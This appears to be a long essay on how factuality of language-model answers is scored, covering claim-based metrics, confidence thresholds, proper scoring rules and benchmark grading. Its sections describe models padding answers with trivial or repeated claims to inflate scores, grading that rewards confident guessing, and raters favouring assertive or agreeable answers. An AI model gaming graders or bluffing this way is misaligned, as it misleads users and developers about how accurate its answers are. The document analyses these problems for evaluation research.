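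Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models can learn this trick. They trained two small models to write biographies full of either repetitions or statements that are true of almost anybody. They then scored the biographies using FActScore, with and without CORE, a filter they had designed.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
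| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 28 points higher with trivial biographies than Mistral did with ordinary ones. It gained less from repetition, perhaps because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it. SAFE's relevance check did not help. Mistral's trivial biographies scored 84.8% on SAFE, while its ordinary ones scored 61.7%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

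CORE works between the splitting and the checking. It selects a set of claims in which no claim follows from another, so a paraphrase cannot count twice. Among the possible sets, it chooses the one with the greatest total weight, where the weight of a claim c is

weight(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a list of things that are obvious for a given kind of text. For biographies, it might include "X is a person", "X exists" and "X is famous". A claim that follows from the list has a probability of 1 and a weight of 0, and CORE leaves it out. The grader then checks the remaining claims.

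This is Bar-Hillel and Carnap's logarithmic measure of content, with the obvious facts taken as given. Here it only determines which claims count, and a separate check determines whether they are supported. Someone who thinks information can be false would describe the two steps as measuring information and then testing its truth. Floridi could accept the same procedure, since he requires information to be true and also excludes tautologies. FActScore enforces only the truth requirement.

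A simpler way to use such weights is to count bits instead of claims. Each of B's three claims had a probability of 1/2, so each carries one bit. A trivial truth with a probability of 0.99 carries 0.014 bits, and seven of them together carry 0.1 bits. The padded answer then has 2.1 true bits out of 3.1, a score of 0.68, which is almost the same as B's score without the padding.

An improbable claim gets a high weight even though it may be of no use to anyone. For example, "The mayor's umbrella has eleven ribs" carries more bits than "It is raining". Jiang and colleagues allow for this by optionally multiplying the weight by a relevance judgement of 0 or 1.

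Amatya and colleagues found that about two fifths of the long answers they examined contained claims that were supported but did not address the prompt. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. The true effect may be smaller, since two human annotators who agreed with each other endorsed only 55% of the filter's removals. Amatya and colleagues also found that a reward based on the number of supported claims rose with the number of irrelevant ones.

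Two works from October 2026 build the remedy into the reward. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) checks each sentence against the question alone and gives no credit if the question already supports it. It calls this a vacuity test, which is close to Floridi's idea of vacuity because such a sentence rules out nothing that the question left open. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) counts a unit towards precision only if it is correct and necessary, and combines this precision with a weighted measure of how much of the required content the answer covers.

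*Eat Your Precision* counts only claims that are both correct and necessary, so the padded version of B, with two such claims out of ten, has a precision of 0.2. The padding now lowers the score, whereas with information weights it made almost no difference. But the rule gives an unnecessary truth the same score as a falsehood. Reading an unnecessary truth wastes a few seconds, while a reader who believes a false claim about the wind may take a boat out when it isn't safe. A reward should therefore have separate penalties, a small one for length and a larger one for error.

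### Important claims and omissions

Weighting every claim equally also hides mistakes about what the user asked. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many planets the solar system has. An answer that says "nine" and then adds many correct details still scores well, because the wrong number is only one claim among many.

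To measure the problem, they took answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model make two altered versions of each, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that falsified it. For example, the original answer to a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to named the Apache. One altered version dropped that sentence, and the other began by calling him Sioux. For questions with a single answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for the originals, 82.8% with the key fact missing and 76.6% with it falsified.

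Wanner and colleagues then had a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, and scored only the vital ones. Precision on single-answer questions now fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key fact was false. It barely changed when the key fact was missing, because precision covers only the claims an answer makes. They also measured recall of vital facts against a list drawn from source documents, and it fell from 52.4% to 27.5%.

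A stricter test, which flags an answer if any vital claim is wrong, caught 89.5% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45.0% of the originals. Some of those originals may have contained real errors, so the flags weren't necessarily all false alarms. Still, a test that rejects nearly half of ordinary answers would be difficult to use as a reward.

An omission can mislead a reader, not just leave them uninformed. Suppose a sailor asks whether it is a good day to go out and hears only that it is hot. The sailor may conclude that there is no strong wind, but the answer contains no claim about wind for a grader to check. Its only claim is true, so its precision is perfect. Its recall falls, but if all facts are weighted equally, it falls by the same amount as if the answer had mentioned the wind and left out the heat. A grader could catch this omission by using a list of reference facts that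 marks the wind as vital, provided that whoever wrote the list had thought of it.

### Miller's weather argument

Weights do not help if there is no correct way to divide an answer into claims. In 1974 David Miller used a weather example to argue that the number of errors in a theory depends on the language used to state it.

Suppose again that it is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says that it is cold, rainy and windy, and another that it is cold, dry and still. The first has made one mistake and the second three. We can also call the weather *Minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so these three terms describe the same eight possible situations as the original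 three.

| | In the old words | Errors | In the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| First forecaster | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Second forecaster | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Neither forecaster has changed their mind, but the first one's precision has fallen from 0.67 to 0 and the second one's has risen from 0 to 0.67. Their scores for truthlikeness and partial truth reverse in the same way.

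Logic alone does not favour either vocabulary, because each can be defined in terms of the other. We could call "Minnesotan" an artificial compound of heat and rain, but someone who grew up with the new words could say the same about "rainy", which for them means either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan. Some philosophers answer that there is still a reason in the world itself to prefer one vocabulary, because some properties are basic and others are built out of them. Pavel Tichý, whose measure of truthlikeness Miller was attacking, published replies in 1976 and 1978, which *conceptual dependence of verisimilitude* regards as a refutation.

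Weighting claims by informativeness does not solve the problem either. Each new claim has a probability of 1/2 and is independent of the other two, so each carries one bit, like the old ones. Some scores do stay the same in both languages. Both forecasts are false in either language, and each leaves open one situation out of eight. Miller's argument therefore does not affect a developer who gives credit only to answers that are true as a whole, but all false answers then get the same score.

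The way a grader divides answers into claims can change which answer scores higher, even when the claims are ordinary facts. Suppose a person was born in 1900 and died in 1970, aged 70. One biography gives the dates as 1910 and 1970, and another gives them as 1910 and 1980. If the grader counts the two dates, the first biography has one right and the second has none. If it counts the year of birth and the age at death, the first has none right, because it implies an age of 60, and the second has one.

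The question often determines which description to use. If a user asks for two dates, the grader should count dates. A developer needs only a vocabulary that suits the reader's purpose, which is a much weaker requirement than the objective ranking of false theories that Miller argued against. But a request such as "Tell me about this person" does not determine whether to count dates or ages, and developers built claim-based metrics for such requests.

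### How splitting changes the score

Even graders that use the same vocabulary divide the same text differently. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four claims: it is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world. Someone who thinks the praise is undeserved would score this list 2 out of 4 but the undivided sentence 0.

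VeriScore deliberately keeps more information in each claim. It treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as a single claim and counts it as supported only if every part is. An answer that gives the wrong year scores 0, whereas a grader that checks the founding, the year and the place separately would give it 0.67. Choosing whether to split a sentence this way is like choosing whether to judge B as a whole or judge its three claims separately.

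*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several ways of splitting text into claims and found that FActScore depends on which one the grader uses. A higher score did not mean the splitting was better. With one method, only 86% of the claims followed from the original text, so a model could gain or lose credit for things it had never said. The paper recommends discarding claims that don't follow from the text before checking the rest.

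Results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that the effect of splitting on the score depends on the text. They replaced FActScore's instructions for splitting with a set that produces smaller pieces. The two versions gave 54.0% and 53.9% on Mistral's ordinary biographies, but 83.0% and 75.9% on its trivial ones. A developer who compared the two methods only on ordinary text might conclude that the choice hardly matters, then find that it does once training has changed how the model writes.

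Splitting an answer into claims also gives different results from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same grader twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. In a sample of 300 extracted claims, both human annotators judged that 24 were not claims.

*DecMetrics* (2025) proposes scoring the splitting itself. One of its metrics, completeness, measures whether the claims together still support the original text. This would detect a splitter that loses information, but it would not distinguish between using dates and using ages, since either can describe the biography completely.

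### Choosing units and weights

The comparison is fairest if the developer fixes the units before seeing any answers. The developer then scores all answers to a question against the same list of facts, described in the same words, so a model cannot raise its score by dividing its statements more finely. Wanner and colleagues trace this approach to the "nuggets" that Ellen Voorhees introduced in 2003 for evaluating answers. A nugget is a small piece of information that helps to answer a particular question.

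A fixed list of reference facts cannot cover everything a model might invent. If a biography invents a prison sentence, no reference fact will cover it, and recall will be unaffected. The grader therefore also has to split the answer into claims and check them, as Jafari and colleagues do. These claims should not overlap, or one mistake may lose the answer several points. Details that are useful only in combination should stay in the same claim, so that a correct dose attached to the wrong drug does not earn partial credit.

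The weights have to reflect both what the reader needs and what the reader already knows, so that trivial truths count for almost nothing. CORE supplies a version of the weighting for what the reader already knows. To weight for what the reader needs, Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic, then add the two ratings in proportions the developer chooses. Neither rating measures how much harm a false claim would do, so the penalty for an error needs a separate setting, like the φ in the score by Cevolani, Crupi and Festa.

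Such weights are easiest to justify when a question has one answer. In tests by Wanner and colleagues, the original answers to single-answer questions had about 4 vital claims out of 22, while answers to open-ended questions had about 11 out of 29. The researchers point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace or achievements, and they leave open where the numerical weights should come from.

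## Scoring confidence, guesses and refusals to answer

A user asks a language model which way the wind is blowing. Suppose that north, east, south and west are equally likely in advance, and that the model leans slightly towards west, giving it a 30% chance. Truth-only content, the measure that Cevolani attaches to the strictest reading of the veridicality thesis, gives a true answer credit for the share of possibilities it rules out and gives a false answer nothing. A true "west" rules out three directions of the four and scores 0.75, so the model can expect

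0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.225

"I don't know" leaves all four directions open, as a tautology does, and scores 0. No answer scores lower, so to maximize its score a model should guess, even with only a 1% chance of being right. An objective based only on a literal reading of the thesis would therefore train a model to make things up whenever it did not know the answer.

The measure does reward some hedging. Suppose the model gives west 30%, north and south 25% each, and east 20%. "West or north" is then 55% likely to be true and rules out half the possibilities, so its expected score is 0.275, which is higher than the score for "west" alone. A model that gave west 70% would do better to answer "west" alone. Truth-only content therefore encourages a model to be as precise as its confidence allows, but never to answer "I don't know".

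### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models use a cruder scale, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that under such grading, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Abstaining always earns 0, while any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the paper, a model that guesses "September 10" for someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and over thousands of questions the guessing model outscores a more careful one.

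Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the same work, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a grader rate answers from 1 to 10, but the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details. Letting models search the web does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

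Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick o4-mini, which misinforms more people. Accuracy scores can have this effect even if nobody trains on the benchmark, because developers also use them to choose data, architectures and training methods.

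Right-or-wrong grading gives models a stronger incentive to guess than scoring by truth-only content does. When the expected answer is "west", a grader will usually reject "west or north", so the model also loses the reward for hedging.

### Confidence thresholds

The remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is to tell the model, as part of each question, how confident it should be before it answers. With a threshold of t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

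penalty = t / (1 − t)

A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. (The original preprint prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.) With a threshold of 50%, the guess about the wind has an expected score of −0.4, and the model should abstain. With a threshold of 20% the penalty is only 0.25 and the expected score is 0.125, so it should answer.

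India's JEE engineering entrance exam penalizes errors, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add something new by stating the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric", because the right penalty varies with the situation. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If a test hides its penalty, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and no single model will score best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the test states the penalty, the best policy is always to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold set by the penalty and otherwise to abstain. A tester can check whether a model follows this policy by comparing its answers and errors across several thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence as a number.

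Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. They also built a simple safeguard against errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table gives each model's average score without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
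| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Kalai and colleagues conclude that scoring by accuracy discourages developers from adopting such safeguards and that open rubrics encourage them. The table clearly shows the discouraging effect of accuracy. The encouragement seems to come more from the penalty than from announcing it, because the safeguard also raised every score in the middle column, where the models were not told about the penalty. Without the safeguard, announcing the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so both models could adjust their caution when told the stakes.

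They did not adjust enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard had negative scores, so each would have done better by refusing every question. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this overconfidence.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. The scheme also sorts every reply into correct, incorrect or abstaining, with no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess west". It penalises a date that is wrong by a day as heavily as one that is wrong by a century.

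### Scores for stated probabilities

A model can convey more by giving a probability than by only choosing whether to answer. The scoring rule should then give the model its best average score for reporting the probability it actually assigns. Such a rule is called proper, but some rules that look sensible are not. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to rain and loses points equal to the gap between its reported probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). It loses 0.42 points on average if it reports 70% but only 0.30 if it reports 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

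The Brier score fixes this by squaring the gap:

Brier penalty = (q − outcome)²

Here q is the stated probability. If the model really holds the probability p, its average penalty works out as (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Nothing it states can change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. The log score is proper too. It gives a forecast

log score = log₂ q(what happened)

which is 0 for a forecast that was certain and right, and falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The Brier penalty for a yes-or-no question can never exceed 1.

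Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier score with ordinary grading. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They argue that a reward for correctness alone harms calibration because it never penalises a guess. Under the combined reward, a model that claims to be certain gets 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, the same as under a threshold of 50%. A bluff about the wind therefore has an expected reward of −0.4. If the model says "west, 30% sure", it can expect p², or 0.09. Guessing still pays slightly better than silence, but only if the guess carries an accurate label.

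The combined reward is closely related to the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose the model states its confidence once, and the grader tries every threshold t from 0 to 100%, counting the model as having answered whenever its confidence is above t. The grader awards 1 − t for a correct answer and deducts t for a wrong one, so the break-even confidence is t. The average score over all thresholds is exactly half the combined reward used by Damani and colleagues. A developer who does not know how cautious future users will want the model to be could treat that reward as a compromise between their preferences.

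The scheme would not work with the log score in place of the Brier score, because a model would score higher with an answer it knew was false than with one that might be right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly labelled "50% sure", would get 0.5 for correctness on average and lose one bit for uncertainty, for a total of −0.5. An answer the model knew was false, labelled "0% sure", would get 0.

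Calibration alone is also too weak a target. If four wind directions occur equally often, a forecaster who gives each one 25% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict the wind on a given day. A proper score gives a better average result to a forecaster who assigns 85% to one direction each day and is right 85% of the time.

### Lu's measure of semantic information

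Lu (2025), in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, turns the log score into a measure of semantic information by comparing what a message leads its receiver to expect with what they expected before:

information = log₂ (probability of the actual state given the message / its prior probability)

Before the forecast, each of the four wind directions has a probability of 0.25. The forecast gives west 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. If the wind is in the west, the forecast conveys log₂(0.85/0.25) = 1.77 bits. If the wind is in the north, it conveys log₂(0.05/0.25) = −2.32 bits. A forecast that repeats the prior probabilities conveys 0 bits whatever the wind direction. A forecast that is certain of the right direction conveys 2 bits, the maximum here, and one that is certain of a wrong direction conveys −∞ bits.

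Lu derives the probabilities from what a statement means. Each statement has a truth function, which gives its degree of truth, from 0 to 1, in every possible state. The forecast behaves like a statement that is fully true if the wind is in the west and 1/17 true otherwise. Its average degree of truth across the four directions is 5/17, which Lu calls its logical probability. The measure then splits into two parts:

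information = log₂ (1 / logical probability) − log₂ (1 / degree of truth in the actual state)

The first part is Bar-Hillel and Carnap's logarithmic measure of content. It is 1.77 bits whatever the wind direction, because it depends only on the forecast. The second part, which Lu calls distortion, is a penalty for being wrong that is subtracted from the first. It is 0 if the wind is in the west and 4.09 bits if it is not.

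Degrees of truth also handle near misses better than Floridi's formula, which gave 201 dinner guests the same score as 2,000 when the true figure was 200. Suppose that every number up to 1,000 was equally likely, and that people understand "201 guests" as less true the further the actual number is from 201, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. "201" then conveys 6.29 bits, compared with 6.32 for "200". The vague truth "between 100 and 200" conveys 3.31 bits, and "220" conveys −5.2 bits. These figures depend on the width of the curve, which the designer must choose. A defender of the veridicality thesis could also say that "201", read this loosely, is not really false.

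The measure removes the reward for bluffing about the wind. If the model reports its real probabilities (30% for west, 25% each for north and south, 20% for east), its expected score is only 0.015 bits, which seems right for a model with so little information. If it reports 85% for west instead, its expected score is −1.1 bits, which is worse than the 0 it would get for not answering.

### Probabilities of states and probabilities of text

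Lu shows that a system that maximises average semantic information also maximises likelihood. This does not amount to a defence of ordinary pre-training, which maximises the likelihood of the next word in a text, because the probabilities in Lu's formula are those of states of the world, such as somebody's age or position.

The corpus in which 70% of the relevant texts name Sydney as Australia's capital shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks Sydney and Canberra are equally likely to be the capital, and takes a model's probabilities as the chance that each one is. The table compares the loss on text with the information the reader would receive, as Lu measures it.

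| Model | Loss on text, in bits (lower is better) | Information about the capital, in bits (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the corpus (30% Canberra) | 0.88 | −0.74 |
| Undecided | 1.00 | 0 |
| Nearly sure of the false answer | 2.00 | −5.64 |
| Nearly sure of the true answer | 4.66 | 0.99 |

Both columns use logarithms of the same probabilities, but they rank the models differently. The loss on text averages over what people wrote, so it measures how well a model imitates them. Lu's measure uses the likelihood of the true state, here the probability the model gives to the actual capital, and therefore measures truth. The model with the best loss on text leaves its reader worse off than having no model, and the model with the worst loss on text scores best on Lu's measure.

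The word "calibrated" has the same double meaning. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, its co-author Santosh Vempala says that pre-trained models are calibrated but cannot tell fact from fiction. He is describing calibration to text. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, since it should not hallucinate. A user who is told "I am 90% sure" needs the other kind of calibration, in which nine out of ten such answers are true.

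To measure likelihood over states, a developer needs examples in which somebody has recorded the actual state. If those records are sentences from the web, and most of them give Sydney as the answer, Lu's measure will reward the model for outputting Sydney.

### Should a falsehood score zero or less?

Lu writes that "wrong hypotheses convey negative information". Lu also accepts that any sentence that can be true or false provides semantic information. The paper oddly attributes this neutral position to Floridi. For Floridi, a false forecast provides zero information, not a negative amount.

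The argument for a negative score is that a false forecast leaves a person who believes it further from the truth, since their probability for the true direction falls from 25% to 5%. A score of zero would imply that the forecast made no difference. Lu explains the loss in terms of codes. A receiver who uses the forecast to assign short codes to likely events and long codes to unlikely ones will save 1.77 bits in recording the wind if the forecast was right, and need 2.32 extra bits if it was wrong.

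The argument for scoring false information at zero is that the harm it does is not an amount of information. The negative figure depends on the receiver adopting the probabilities in the message. Someone who knows the source is unreliable may ignore a false forecast and lose nothing, or even learn something by reversing it. The harm to someone who believes the message also depends on plans unrelated to it. A false report of calm weather harms a sailor far more than an office worker, though it moves both equally far from the truth.

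Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than the signs of their scores suggest, because a model's choice between answering and abstaining depends only on the gaps between the scores. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error produces the same behaviour as giving 0 for an abstention and deducting t/(1 − t) for an error. With a confidence threshold of 75%, a developer can either deduct three points for an error or give three quarters of a point for "I don't know". A believer in the veridicality thesis can therefore score falsehoods at zero and still discourage guessing, provided that abstaining earns some credit. That credit has to reward the model for sparing the user an error, since "I don't know" contains no information about the wind.

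Truthlikeness can already score an error below silence without using negative numbers. With equal weights, it gives a tautology 0.5 and a completely false description 0. For simple claims, it adds as much for a truth as it subtracts for a falsehood, so a model should include a claim only if it is more than 50% sure of it. The adjustable score of Cevolani, Crupi and Festa, in which one false claim cancels φ true ones, allows other thresholds. Its φ plays the same role as the penalty of Kalai and colleagues, so a φ of 3 raises the threshold to 75%.

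The thesis that information must be true ranks true answers above false ones, but it doesn't determine where between them a refusal to answer belongs. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't assign scores. Developers have to base the scores on how much errors would harm the people who use the answers, and they need these scores whichever definition of information is correct.

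### Benchmarks that penalise errors

SimpleQA's designers proposed a score in which errors cost points and abstentions cost nothing, but developers have often reported plain accuracy instead. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, made the penalty part of the headline figure. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and their original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search. The instructions say that it is better to abstain than to be wrong, though they do not specify a threshold. The score is

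index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

which runs from −100 to 100 and implies a threshold of 50%. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" earns a point and "28.0" loses one. "25" counts as partially correct and earns nothing, the same as "I'm not certain", so the index gives no credit for being close.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, 39% against 36%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly, a figure Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate. The model that refused most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

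Scores have risen quickly since then. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Even so, at the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46, all much higher than a model would score by declining every question.

The models' order depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a score of 46, so it was wrong about 22% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, so it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. The table shows roughly what the same answers would have scored under other penalties.

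| Points lost per error | Implied threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | −130 |

The ranking reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about half a point. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude Fable 5.1, which might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated a penalty of 9. Still, the more accurate model is the worse choice for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

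In a September comparison on the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model got 1.8 percentage points more of all questions right and 1.8 points more wrong, which put the change at the threshold and left the two models with the same index. With a penalty of 3, the newer model would have scored lower.

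The hallucination rate is a poor objective on its own because a model can lower it by refusing to answer, and can reach 0% by refusing every question. TruthfulQA's truth score has the same weakness.

The company's overall ranking of models combines accuracy with the hallucination rate in another way. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the total, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. A model that never answered would thus score a third of the points available for this benchmark. The formula also means that how confident a model must be before a guess improves its expected score depends on how much it knows. At a hallucination rate of 10%, a model that gets a fifth of the questions right gains from any guess that is more than 40% likely to be correct, while one that gets three fifths right needs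 about 59%. The better-informed model therefore has to be more cautious about the same question, which seems hard to justify.

Some newer tests are stricter. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from the software company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Lawyers have reason to want such a rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions some who had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting invented cases they believed were real. But the rule, like the veridicality thesis applied to a whole document, sets the lowest score at zero. A model therefore risks its whole score by including a citation it has low confidence in, but once it has invented one case, inventing a second doesn't lower its score any further.

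## What stands in for the truth when answers are graded

A grader scoring an answer about the weather in the imaginary town has to know that it is hot, rainy and windy there. Floridi assumes this kind of knowledge and calls it "localised omniscience", meaning perfect and complete information about the situation a statement describes. He also assumes that every source is genuine and that nothing garbles the message on the way. These assumptions let him set aside measurement errors and sceptical doubts, which he thinks don't belong in an outline of the theory. He concedes that people will often have to approximate in real cases.

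Training rewards agreement with a reference, which is whatever the grader compares answers with, because no developer has an omniscient grader. Rewarding agreement rewards truth only where the reference is right.

### Stored answers

The simplest reference is an answer key. For each of the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA, at least two people supplied a web page to support the stored answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) audited the dataset in *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed near-duplicates, questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and surplus questions on overrepresented topics, which left 1,218. They then compared the stored answers with the cited pages and with what search-equipped models found. They cut 101 questions that were ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, and another 44 whose sources gave numbers more than 5% away from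 the stored answer, together 12% of the questions they checked.

The share of wrong answers in the original key could be higher or lower, because some of the discarded questions may have had correct answers, and Haas and colleagues corrected other answers instead of discarding the questions. In the earlier steps they favoured difficult questions, keeping those that three leading models had all got wrong. When the stored answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so this selection probably concentrated the faulty questions. Any benchmark that keeps only hard questions runs the same risk.

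The original grader also rejected numbers that did not match the stored figure to the last digit. One model answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, and the grader marked this incorrect because the stored answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues gave each numerical answer an acceptable range, with no tolerance for small counts, about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. Between the start of the source checks and the introduction of these ranges, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 58.4%, although the model had not changed.

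Stored answers also go out of date. One example question in the revised grading instructions is how many citations a well-known AI paper has, and any answer between 118,000 and 122,000 counts as correct. As citations accumulate, the true figure will eventually be marked wrong while the old one is still marked correct. Putting a date in the question, as in the one about Edinburgh Castle, prevents this.

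### Documents

Other tests use documents as the reference. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions, and their designers confirmed that the answers appear in Wikipedia. In a grounding test, the model receives a document and the grader checks whether the answer agrees with it. Such a test measures faithfulness to a source. If the document names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the grader would accept "Sydney" and reject the true answer, "Canberra." A user who asks for a summary wants faithfulness, and "The article says that the capital is Sydney" is both faithful and true. But a faithfulness score is misleading when a developer reports it as a measure of truthfulness.

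Searching the web gives the grader more documents, but they may be wrong too. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) quotes Google's warning about a feature that checked Gemini's statements against search results. The page the feature found might contradict the statement it appeared to support, or might itself be inaccurate.

Agreement among many pages is weak evidence if they all copied the same source. Floridi (2011), adapting Wittgenstein, remarks in *Semantic Information and the Correctness Theory of Truth* that nobody could check a newspaper by buying a second copy of the same issue. If a hundred web pages took the 10 percent myth from the 1936 introduction to Dale Carnegie's book, a grader that consults all of them is still relying on one source.

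### Model judges and human raters

Developers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference, or whether it is true. To find weaknesses in the judge used for SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues had it grade each answer ten times with high randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. The judge was inconsistent on approximations, hedged answers and correct answers with extra details. In one case, the reference answer was that an astronomer could classify 200 stars an hour, and the tested model's answer was 180. Repeated grading does not reveal errors that the judge makes consistently.

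Comparing a judge with people has a similar limitation. SAFE, for example, agreed with its human annotators on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 disagreements. If those 100 were typical, the people were wrong on at least 21% of all claims (0.28 × 0.76) and SAFE on at least 7% (0.28 × 0.24). These are minimums because they leave out every claim on which both made the same mistake.

Human raters also favor some answers for reasons other than truth. Wachter and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which raters found assertive answers more believable and preferred answers that matched their existing beliefs, whether or not those answers were factual. They caution that more research is needed on how strong and general these effects are. If the effects are general, training on such ratings would reward a model for sounding sure and for agreeing with its reader.

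### When the grader shares a misconception

The damage from a grader's errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. Suppose two graders each have an error rate of 10%. The first errs at random, so it has a 10% chance of giving the wrong verdict on any question. The second is reliable on 90% of questions, but on the other 10% it always rejects the true answer and accepts a popular misconception.

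Two models take the test and get one point for every answer the grader accepts. One model always gives the true answer. The other gives it on nine questions out of ten and repeats the misconception on the tenth. With the first grader, the second model can expect 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 points per question.

| Grader | Model that is always right | Model that repeats the misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
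| Random slips | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shared misconceptions | 0.90 | 1.00 |

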